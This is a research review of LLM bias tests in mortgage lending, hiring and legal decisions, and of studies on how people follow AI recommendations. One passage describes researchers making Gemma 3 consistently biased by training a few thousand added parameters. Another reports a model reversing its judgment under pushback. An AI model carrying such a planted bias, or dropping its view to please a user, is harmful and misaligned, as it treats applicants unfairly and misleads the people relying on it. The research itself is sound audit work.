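The best-known test of LLMs in lending is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), which used 1,000 real US mortgage applications and varied the credit score and stated race. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, about twice the effect of lowering the credit score by 61 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Among applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

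Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns across eight LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and when they signalled race through names or cities. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias closed the approval gap and reduced the interest gap to 0.14 points. Giving a model more financial information may also help. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), recommended rates differed by race in 51% of cases when the model was given little besides a credit score, and generally less often when it was given more detail about the applicant's finances.

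Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report the most recent closely comparable test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved applicants in both groups at about the same rate. Two of the hiring audits also covered credit.

| Test | Models | How race was signalled | Black applicants compared with White applicants |
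|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, tested in 2024 | Stated | 8.5 percentage points fewer approvals |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Names | About equal approvals |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models, tested in 2026 | Names | No significant difference |
| Chupilkin | 18 models, tested in 2026 | Stated | Ratings 0.94 points higher out of 100 |

None of the newer tests repeats the 2024 design exactly. Chupilkin, for example, used a $10,000 personal loan instead of a mortgage. Together, though, their results suggest that most newer models no longer penalise Black borrowers in this kind of test. Exceptions include Claude Sonnet 5, which rated Black applicants lower for credit.

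A model's internal activity can differ by race even when its decisions are equal. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference in Gemma's internal activity between applications with Black and White names, and found that it grew as the model processed the application. When they added this difference to the model's activity on approved applications with White names, most of the approvals became refusals. The reverse change had little effect. Another model, Qwen2.5, showed the opposite pattern.

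The researchers added the difference at 5 to 40 times its natural size, so the result doesn't mean that race had a hidden effect on ordinary decisions. They could also make the model consistently biased by adding and training fewer than 6,000 new parameters in a single layer, without changing its original 12 billion, which is a more practical concern. A bank that adapts a model to its own data should therefore test the adapted version.

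Models can also treat individuals arbitrarily even when average outcomes are equal across groups. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had three models decide what US financial companies should do about customers' complaints. LLMs first rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, under instructions to keep every fact. On 1,000 fresh complaints, how often the models awarded money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed important facts, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent LLMs found no such change.

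A fair model may also be bad at the work. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (June 2026) tested general-purpose models on mortgage tasks such as matching payroll deposits to an employer's records. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.1% of them exactly right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 51.4%. The test imitated someone pasting a loan file into a chatbot, so software designed for lenders may do better.

### Start-ups with known outcomes

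When researchers test whether an LLM can pick successful start-ups, the model's training data may already include the outcomes. A model trained on text from 2024 can identify the founder of a famous company and report the company's known success as a prediction.

*VCBench* (2025), a test of nine LLMs, reduces this leakage by anonymising 9,000 founder profiles. It removes names and replaces identifying details with broader categories, but keeps information such as education and work history. In tests where models tried to identify the founders, anonymisation cut the risk by more than 90%. The founders DeepSeek-V3 picked had succeeded at over six times the average rate in the dataset. By comparison, leading venture capital firms do 2.9 times as well as the market.

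This comparison favours the models. About 9% of founders in the dataset succeeded, compared with 1.9% in the market, so the two multiples have different baselines. DeepSeek-V3 also picked very few founders, whereas a fund has to fill a portfolio and persuade founders to take its money. Anonymisation can't remove hindsight about whole industries. If a model's training data shows which kinds of company later boomed, the model can pick those kinds without recognising any founder. To rule this out, researchers would need to record a model's picks now and wait years for the results.

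### Legal cases

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Prompts designed to make it decide more like a judge didn't work.

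Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case in which the court had to choose between the laws of two states. Some versions contained a firm rule for choosing, and others a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally expected result every time, while 61 federal judges did so about half the time. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 can apply stated law consistently, at least in this case, but weaker evidence that it is a better judge, because a flexible standard gives judges discretion, and using that discretion isn't necessarily a mistake.

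*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their weaknesses included invented facts and wrong citations. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones.

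In a real case, lawyers try to persuade the judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far the better advocate wins regardless of the case. They chose 15 appeals from the US, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four LLMs wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of other or the same LLMs acted as judge. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those cases, the judge's persuadability is

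|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score is 0 if each advocate wins half the time and 0.5 if one always wins. Since the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, a judge whose decisions depended only on the merits would score close to 0. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven match-ups, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, so some persuadability isn't a defect. A result that depends on which side's argument comes first is harder to justify. For GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, swapping the order changed the winner in 58% of cases. That model also had one of the lowest persuadability scores, probably because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad.

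Swapping the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice of winner in only 11% of cases, which may be little more than chance. When given no arguments, the model gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical requests could produce different answers in 8% to 15% of cases.

Suttle and Lillis also gave each model a one-sided argument against its original decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 11% of cases when the argument came in a fresh request, but in 55% when it came as a reply to the model's earlier answer. If a chatbot agrees with a judge only after the judge disputes its draft, its agreement is therefore not a second opinion.

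### The finished product and the person who reads its output

These experiments test a model with the researchers' instructions, but an employer or bank buys a product with its own instructions. The product may also hide names, apply fixed rules first or run on an older, cheaper model. These choices can matter as much as the model, since one sentence in the prompt closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap.

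The cut-off score also affects who passes. In Chupilkin's hiring test, White men without degrees averaged 92.7 and Black women with degrees averaged 96.4. With a cut-off of 90, the average applicant from either group would pass, but with a cut-off of 95, only the average Black woman with a degree would. Outsiders rarely know the cut-off or the prompt, so they can't calculate a product's effect from a test of the model inside it.

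These tests also didn't show the model's output to anyone making a real decision. A small bias in the ranking can keep the eleventh applicant from getting the job if a recruiter reads only the top ten résumés, but it may have no effect if she reads them all and forms her own view.

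## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's recommendation

Measuring how many mistakes a model makes doesn't show whether a person would catch them. To test that, researchers vary the recommendations people see and check whether their decisions change too.

### Shortlisting with a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three men to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Four of the applicants were qualified, and the researchers had matched them in quality. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers signalled race through names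 and roles in organisations, such as treasurer of a Black student union. The fifth applicant was unqualified. The researchers took picking him as a sign of inattention and discarded the 15% of rounds in which participants did so.

The researchers made the recommendations themselves but presented them as an AI's. The first round had no recommendations, and the other three rounds came in random order. In the neutral round, the recommendations were for one White and one non-White applicant. In the severely biased round, they were for both applicants of one race and neither of the other. For the mildly biased round, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés, then copied the rate at which those models preferred White applicants. Other participants saw the same degrees of bias in favor of non-White applicants.

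These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants picked more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Mild bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Mild bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

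Participants had to pick three people, so every valid shortlist had two applicants of one race and one of the other. The 90% is therefore not the share of interviews that went to White applicants. When the recommendations were severely biased toward White applicants, a White applicant had a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified non-White applicant had a 55% chance. The ratio between those chances is 0.58 under severe bias and 0.71 under mild bias, both below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Without recommendations, the chances were almost equal.

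The four applicants were equally good, so participants who followed the AI did not choose a worse candidate. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close choice. This is not quite automation bias, because nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI. Participants also saw only one round with each degree of bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter might notice one over hundreds of files if she looked for it. But many real shortlists also come down to close choices, where a biased tool could determine who gets an interview without recommending anyone unsuitable.

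Participants' opinions of the tool were a poor guide to its influence. Some said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. When the recommendations were severely biased in line with common stereotypes about race and status, these participants' choices differed by only 4% on average from those they made without AI. When the bias went against those stereotypes, the difference was 49%. They may have guarded only against the kind of bias they expected. Whatever the reason, a reviewer's sincere statement that she ignored a recommendation is weak evidence that she did.

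Some participants took an implicit association test before the task instead of after it. This test, common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores didn't predict their choices. If taking the test did affect choices, it may have done so by reminding people of bias.

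### Professionals who knew the tool could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, on people who hire and lend for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". For the hiring task, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the lending task, they received 100 points, worth about €4.30. The 100 points grew to 300, and applicants chose how much to pay back.

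The researchers used these results to train two kinds of tool. The "generic" one used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" one left out gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair tool's grades and a third saw the generic tool's. Their pay depended on how many sums their chosen applicant had solved or how much the borrower had repaid. The researchers told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

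The professionals followed the generic tool as readily as others followed the fair tool. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair tool removed this preference, and the generic tool turned it into a preference for men. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians.

Yet nobody in this experiment followed the software very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, say a plus against a minus, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the tool's advice, but those with a tool earned no more than those without. They made too little use of the tool's predictions and still took on its bias. Both can happen because a small influence is enough to reverse a small preference. If reviewers choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, and a tool changes five of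 those choices to the man, they choose her in only 47.

Before the task, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices equally strongly whether they used the fair tool, the generic one or none, so removing bias from software doesn't remove it from the decision.

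In interviews afterwards, participants said they represented their employer's point of view. They showed no wish to challenge company guidelines and put the company's interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviews help explain their motives but cover only 13 volunteers, and the experiment had no employer whose rules they could follow. If the finding is right, telling reviewers to watch for discrimination will achieve little in a company that rewards them for something else.

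The two experiments differ too much for either 90% or 55% to serve as a general rate of agreement. The American participants chose among equally good applicants and earned the same whatever they did. The Europeans could see differences between applicants, had money at stake and had their own views on which differences mattered. People probably rely on a recommendation more when they have no other reason to choose.

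### Judges, police officers and lawyers

Early experiments on court decisions mostly used members of the public as participants. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people became more accurate when they saw an algorithm's risk predictions, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The predictions reduced false alarms about both Black and White defendants, but their effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

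Green and Chen then asked whether better predictions lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), 2,140 members of the public decided on pretrial release or on government loans for home improvements. The risk score made them weigh risk more heavily relative to other goals. This shift increased the racial gap in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced the loans granted by 8.3%. So a score can change a reviewer's priorities even if she never follows it blindly.

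Professionals don't necessarily resist algorithms more than the public does. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2022 survey of 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including some judges. Participants received advice about criminal cases from different sources. When predicting new offences, they gave more weight to an algorithm than to their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants based on face recognition, they relied more on the algorithm than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, they gave an algorithm about as much weight as a judge, but less than a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

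The same people expressed scepticism about algorithms, so a survey of attitudes alone would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. That behaviour may still have been sensible, because eyewitnesses are often wrong. The experiments measured how much weight people gave to advice, not whether they could recognise bad advice.

Judges can also read the same score differently depending on the defendant. In a 2020 experiment, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 US judges an invented sentencing case and varied whether the defendant was poor or relatively well off. Risk information made the judges less likely to imprison the well-off defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one. An audit of the risk formula would not have revealed this difference, because it arose only when the judges used the formula.

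### Why people follow a recommendation

A reviewer who agrees with the software may have anchored on the first number she saw, wanted to save effort, trusted its accuracy, feared blame for rejecting its recommendation, or already held the same view. These explanations call for different remedies, and a simple comparison of decisions with and without AI doesn't show which of them apply.

People can anchor on a number even when they have no reason to trust it. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine proposed about eight months of probation on average, and those who rolled a three proposed about five. Researchers can test whether AI advice has the same effect by varying when people see it. Ujué Agudo and colleagues did this in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop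 Process* (2024), where participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Outside the laboratory, the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports anchoring among Shanghai prosecutors who see an AI's sentencing recommendation first.

It is hard to tell whether people follow a tool's recommendation because they trust it or because doing so saves effort, since a person who trusts a tool has less reason to check it. In a simulated flight task in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error. Participants sometimes missed a problem because the automated aid had not flagged it, which the researchers attributed to reduced vigilance. They also sometimes followed a wrong instruction that more reliable instruments contradicted,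 partly because they ignored the other information and partly because they thought the aid had better judgment.

Another way to test trust in machines is to give people identical advice and vary only its supposed source. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. People followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. Apparent automation bias may therefore sometimes be ordinary deference to advice. In the second experiment, which had 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't reproduce this pattern. The civil servants may have been more careful because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families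 who received childcare benefits.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the AI's recommendations moved people towards White applicants and, when reversed, away from them by about the same amount. This also counts against selective agreement, because the AI could not have moved people in both directions if they followed only the biases they already shared. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people's own preferences and the recommendations both seem to have influenced decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues note that professionals followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with them, but this would happen even if they always gave its advice the same weight, since their own preference would favour the same choice.

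Fear of blame hardly affects people in an anonymous online task. In an office, it could influence whether a recruiter follows the software, since she has to defend overriding it but can point to the score if she follows it. Outsiders may not question her closely, though. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 people rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but adding a human reviewer with the final say closed this gap overall, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. This supports Green's worry that human oversight can make a faulty tool look legitimate.

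### Remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation has the most direct support. Agudo and colleagues' result on timing supports it, and Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants least liked the designs that helped most, so recruiters may look for ways around them.

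Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice, because they become attached to their own answer. *Man and machine* reports a 2019 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure overstates their stubbornness, since they had nothing to change when the algorithm agreed with them. Still, a company that has people decide first should expect them to copy fewer of the tool's errors and reject more of its corrections. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how accurate the tool is.

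Explanations have helped less. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but the generic tool's bias still affected their decisions.

Warnings about bias may do slightly better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions on their own, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. They showed significantly less ethnic and gender bias with the charts than on their own. But the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations, so the advice could have produced much of this improvement.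 Adding charts to the same kind of advice made decisions only marginally fairer. The bias figures were also random, so participants could not have used them to work out which recommendations to distrust, and any benefit probably came from the reminder about bias, as with the implicit association test.

In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Signing a form differs from this kind of accountability because it makes a reviewer formally responsible without anyone checking how well she decides.

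Feedback can help people learn when to trust themselves, but it is hard to provide. In a 2018 study, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. *Man and machine* points out that they were told immediately after each prediction whether it was right. People did considerably worse in later studies without this feedback. A parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right about a prisoner, and it never learns what someone it kept in prison would have done. Recruiters have the same problem with applicants they reject.

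Even with feedback, people may not learn to rely on software to the right degree. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several designs in which members of the public predicted loan repayment or defendants' behaviour on pretrial release. Some designs improved the predictions, but participants in every design were unable to judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, or to rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

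Companies could combine several of these measures. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's full report, recommends giving reviewers guidance on when to override, a way to justify overrides, and data on their own performance and biases. These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test any of them. Training has some experimental support from courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) found that teaching Pakistani judges to use an AI assistant shifted their requests towards limited tasks, such as improving a text, and away from writing whole documents.

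### From a short task to a real job

Most of these tasks lasted minutes, and no applicant or defendant had anything important to lose. That probably makes participants less careful than a judge would be with a real defendant. On the other hand, they hadn't already reviewed hundreds of files that week, and no manager was pressing them to work faster. A 25-minute session also can't show whether a recruiter would, over months, learn which mistakes her software tends to make or stop checking because it is usually right.

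The tasks also leave out much of the information a human reviewer is supposed to consider. Participants in risk-prediction studies typically see a short list of relevant facts, often the same ones the algorithm uses. Judges also read police reports and victims' statements and hear lawyers argue, which gives them more chances both to correct the score and to be distracted. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a good reviewer can add.

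Researchers can't count errors without a right answer to compare decisions against, and questions of fairness often don't have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, argues that a software provider and an employer may define fair hiring differently, which makes it hard to establish that the software unduly influenced a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by making the applicants equally qualified, but real applicants rarely are.

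*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's willingness to follow a risk score as depending partly on the study's design, including which cases come with a score. People try to be consistent, so a judge who has followed the score in several cases may also follow it in the next. An employer could get a more relevant figure for how often its own recruiters follow a tool by planting a few known errors among the recommendations they see, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage X-rays to check that screeners are paying attention.

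## Field evidence from hiring

An employer finds out how well its hires do the job, but almost never how well the people it rejected would have done. This makes screening hard to evaluate. Suppose a company hires 100 of 1,000 applicants and later finds that the hires its software ranked low perform as well as those it ranked high. The score may still be useful, because recruiters may have picked the low-ranked hires for their outstanding interviews, and the hundreds of other low-ranked applicants might have done badly. For the same reason, an employer can't tell from ordinary records whether a particular override was a mistake.

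Nobody knows how any particular rejected applicant would have performed, but researchers can still test which hiring procedure works better. One way is to assign applicants at random to different procedures and count how many from each group end up in the job.

### AI interviews with a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran their experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large companies. PSG received 70,884 applications during the experiment. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the main comparison covers 53,660 people whom the researchers assigned to an interview with either a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter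 reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of those in the human group, a relative difference of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Recruiters gave higher interview scores to the people the AI had interviewed, and generosity does not seem to explain the difference. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. If recruiters had simply been generous, the extra offers would have gone to weaker applicants, and more of them should have dropped out. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, also report no decline in the productivity of the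 people hired.

They attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews that brought out more relevant information. Some of the benefit may also come from separating the interviewer from the judge, since recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had not taken part in. To test this, the company would need a third group in which one recruiter judges another's interviews.

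Recruiters played a large part in these decisions. The AI influenced what they knew about an applicant, but they did the scoring and decided every case that reached them. When the AI had done the interviewing, they gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as their own. That makes sense, since they had not heard the applicant before, and it suggests that they weren't just approving whatever the AI sent them.

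Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, although 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes a follow-up study, reports that offering a choice benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but puts less experienced applicants at a disadvantage.

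### AI reports for recruiters

At PSG, the AI replaced the human interviewer. AI can also interview people who would otherwise get no interview, and give recruiters a report on each. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the researchers are affiliated with.

In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters saw only the applicants' résumés and a keyword-based score, while others also saw the AI's report, which rated each applicant's skills. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had chosen whom. They passed 46% of the applicants chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

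Both groups had the same final interview, so the researchers could compare the two sets of choices fairly. They still could not tell how many good applicants either set of recruiters had missed, and applicants who pass an interview may not do the job well.

The second experiment used the AI interview in ordinary recruitment for a junior programming job, which drew 34,493 applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each of two groups, one screened by the usual method and the other with AI interviews. Twelve from the first group passed the final interview, compared with 19 from the second. A difference of seven people could easily be due to chance, though it became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for applicants' characteristics.

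The reports seem to have helped partly by exposing exaggerated résumés. About 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill for which the AI then gave them its lowest rating, "Not Familiar". An independent programmer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had shown a skill.

This second experiment also shows how small the recruiter's part can be. Of the 25,536 applicants invited to an AI interview, 6,403 completed it, and 287 of those met the platform's fixed standard. Recruiters could choose anyone, but they concentrated on people who had met the standard. If all 35 finalists came from those 287, recruiters made only 252 of the 6,368 rejections among people who completed the interview, or 4%. They also seldom opened the recordings or transcripts, so even for the 287 they relied mostly on the AI's summary.

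The other 19,133 invited applicants never finished the interview, and recruiters in practice ignored them. Résumé quality and personal characteristics explained very little of who dropped out. Aka and colleagues describe another trial, by Mallory Avery and others, in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. An employer that looks only at the quality of its shortlist won't notice these losses.

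### Evaluators who overrode the AI

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) compares human graders, AI-assisted graders and AI alone at an organisation that recruits graduates to teach in rural Ghana. Each of 697 applicants wrote six short essays, which evaluators graded from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Applicants with at least 18 points in total could attend an assessment day, where other staff decided on offers without knowing how anyone had been graded. The researchers randomly chose whether the grades that counted came from a person alone, a person who had seen the AI's grades, or the AI alone.

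| Whose grades counted | Reached 18 points | Attended the assessment day | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's | 59% | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| A person's, after seeing the AI's | 66% | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| The AI's | 93% | 48% | 39% | 26% |

The AI produced more hires partly because it graded generously and let almost everyone through. This costs money because staff have to assess more people. Even with more people let through, 81% of those who attended from the AI group received offers, compared with 73% from the human group. The AI's grades also ranked applicants better. Among roughly the top 50 in each group, those the AI had graded were 17 percentage points more likely to receive an offer.

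Giving evaluators the AI's grades achieved little because the evaluators usually rejected them. When their first grade differed from the AI's, their final grade also differed from it 81% of the time. They had to grade each essay before seeing the AI's grade. In laboratory experiments, this procedure reduces copied errors but can also make people ignore good advice. The evaluators were especially reluctant to raise a grade, overriding the AI 87% of the time when it had graded an essay higher than they had, compared with 45% when it had graded the essay lower.

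Some of this resistance concerned essays that applicants had written with an LLM. Detection software flagged 45% of the essays as machine-written. The criteria didn't include a penalty for these essays, but evaluators overrode the AI more often on them, and this tendency grew as they graded more applications. Evaluators may have been right to doubt that a polished essay showed commitment, but the AI-only group also did better among applicants with mostly machine-written essays.

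The model was an early version of GPT-4, so the exact size of its advantage is out of date. The experiment is still a useful example of people who clearly made their own decisions but did not make better ones. They overrode the model too often to have been rubber-stamping, but two people who graded the same essay agreed on the grade only 44% of the time.

The AI-only procedure also gave more applicants a chance to meet a person. Only 7% of applicants fell short on the AI's grades, compared with 41% on the human evaluators' grades. "AI-only" refers to the first stage, and people still decided who got the job.

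### Recruiters, matching software or both

Researchers can study the fairness of a shortlist by comparing the people selected with the people available, even without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) did this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen an AI-recommended list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip.

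The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each group of candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, as in the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. The ratio was higher when recruiters chose, and it rose as they narrowed their choices.

| Candidates | Recruiters who skipped the AI list | Recruiters who used it and then searched |
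|---|---|---|
| Seen in the results | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Opened for a closer look | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that deliberation makes recruiters' choices fairer and that people and AI together do best. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker because recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of jobs. As a rough check, the ratio for the AI's own top candidates was 0.71 where recruiters used the list and 0.70 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. That gap of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference between recruiters' own ratios with and without the list, so the kind of job could explain much of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI. It can't explain why recruiters did better than the AI, since they did so by a wide margin in both groups of vacancies.

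A ratio closer to 1 isn't always fairer, either. The calculation compares candidates with everyone in the database, including people with no relevant qualifications. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executives and board members. Similarly, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service in which overall parity hid disparities linked to salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

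Jobindex's logs give unusually direct evidence of how much of the selection recruiters did themselves. Recruiters skipped the AI list for 37% of vacancies. On average, they saw 106 CVs in the results for each vacancy, opened 24 and contacted 23 candidates. They could contact someone without opening the full CV, so these figures don't prove that they read the CVs carefully, but they clearly did more than forward the AI's list. The logs end before the employer decides, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the job.

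### Earlier studies of overrides and screening

The best-known field study of overrides, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), examined 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they wanted.

Companies introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. This matters because companies paid for weeks of training, and half of the workers whose employment had ended left within 99 days.

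Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager made exceptions by hiring one applicant over a better-rated one. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was chosen over two greens, which makes two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have been chosen over three greens, making six exceptions, the most possible. The manager's rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

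Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after the researchers accounted for location and the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something important about an applicant, those exceptions should have improved the results.

The green applicants a manager passed over may have been unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this because some passed-over applicants were hired at the same company in a later month, so their employment records exist. Greens hired late stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be certain of. Late-hired greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and late-hired yellows about 12% longer. Applicants still available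 a month later may not be typical of everyone passed over, though the researchers found no sign that delay was related to quality.

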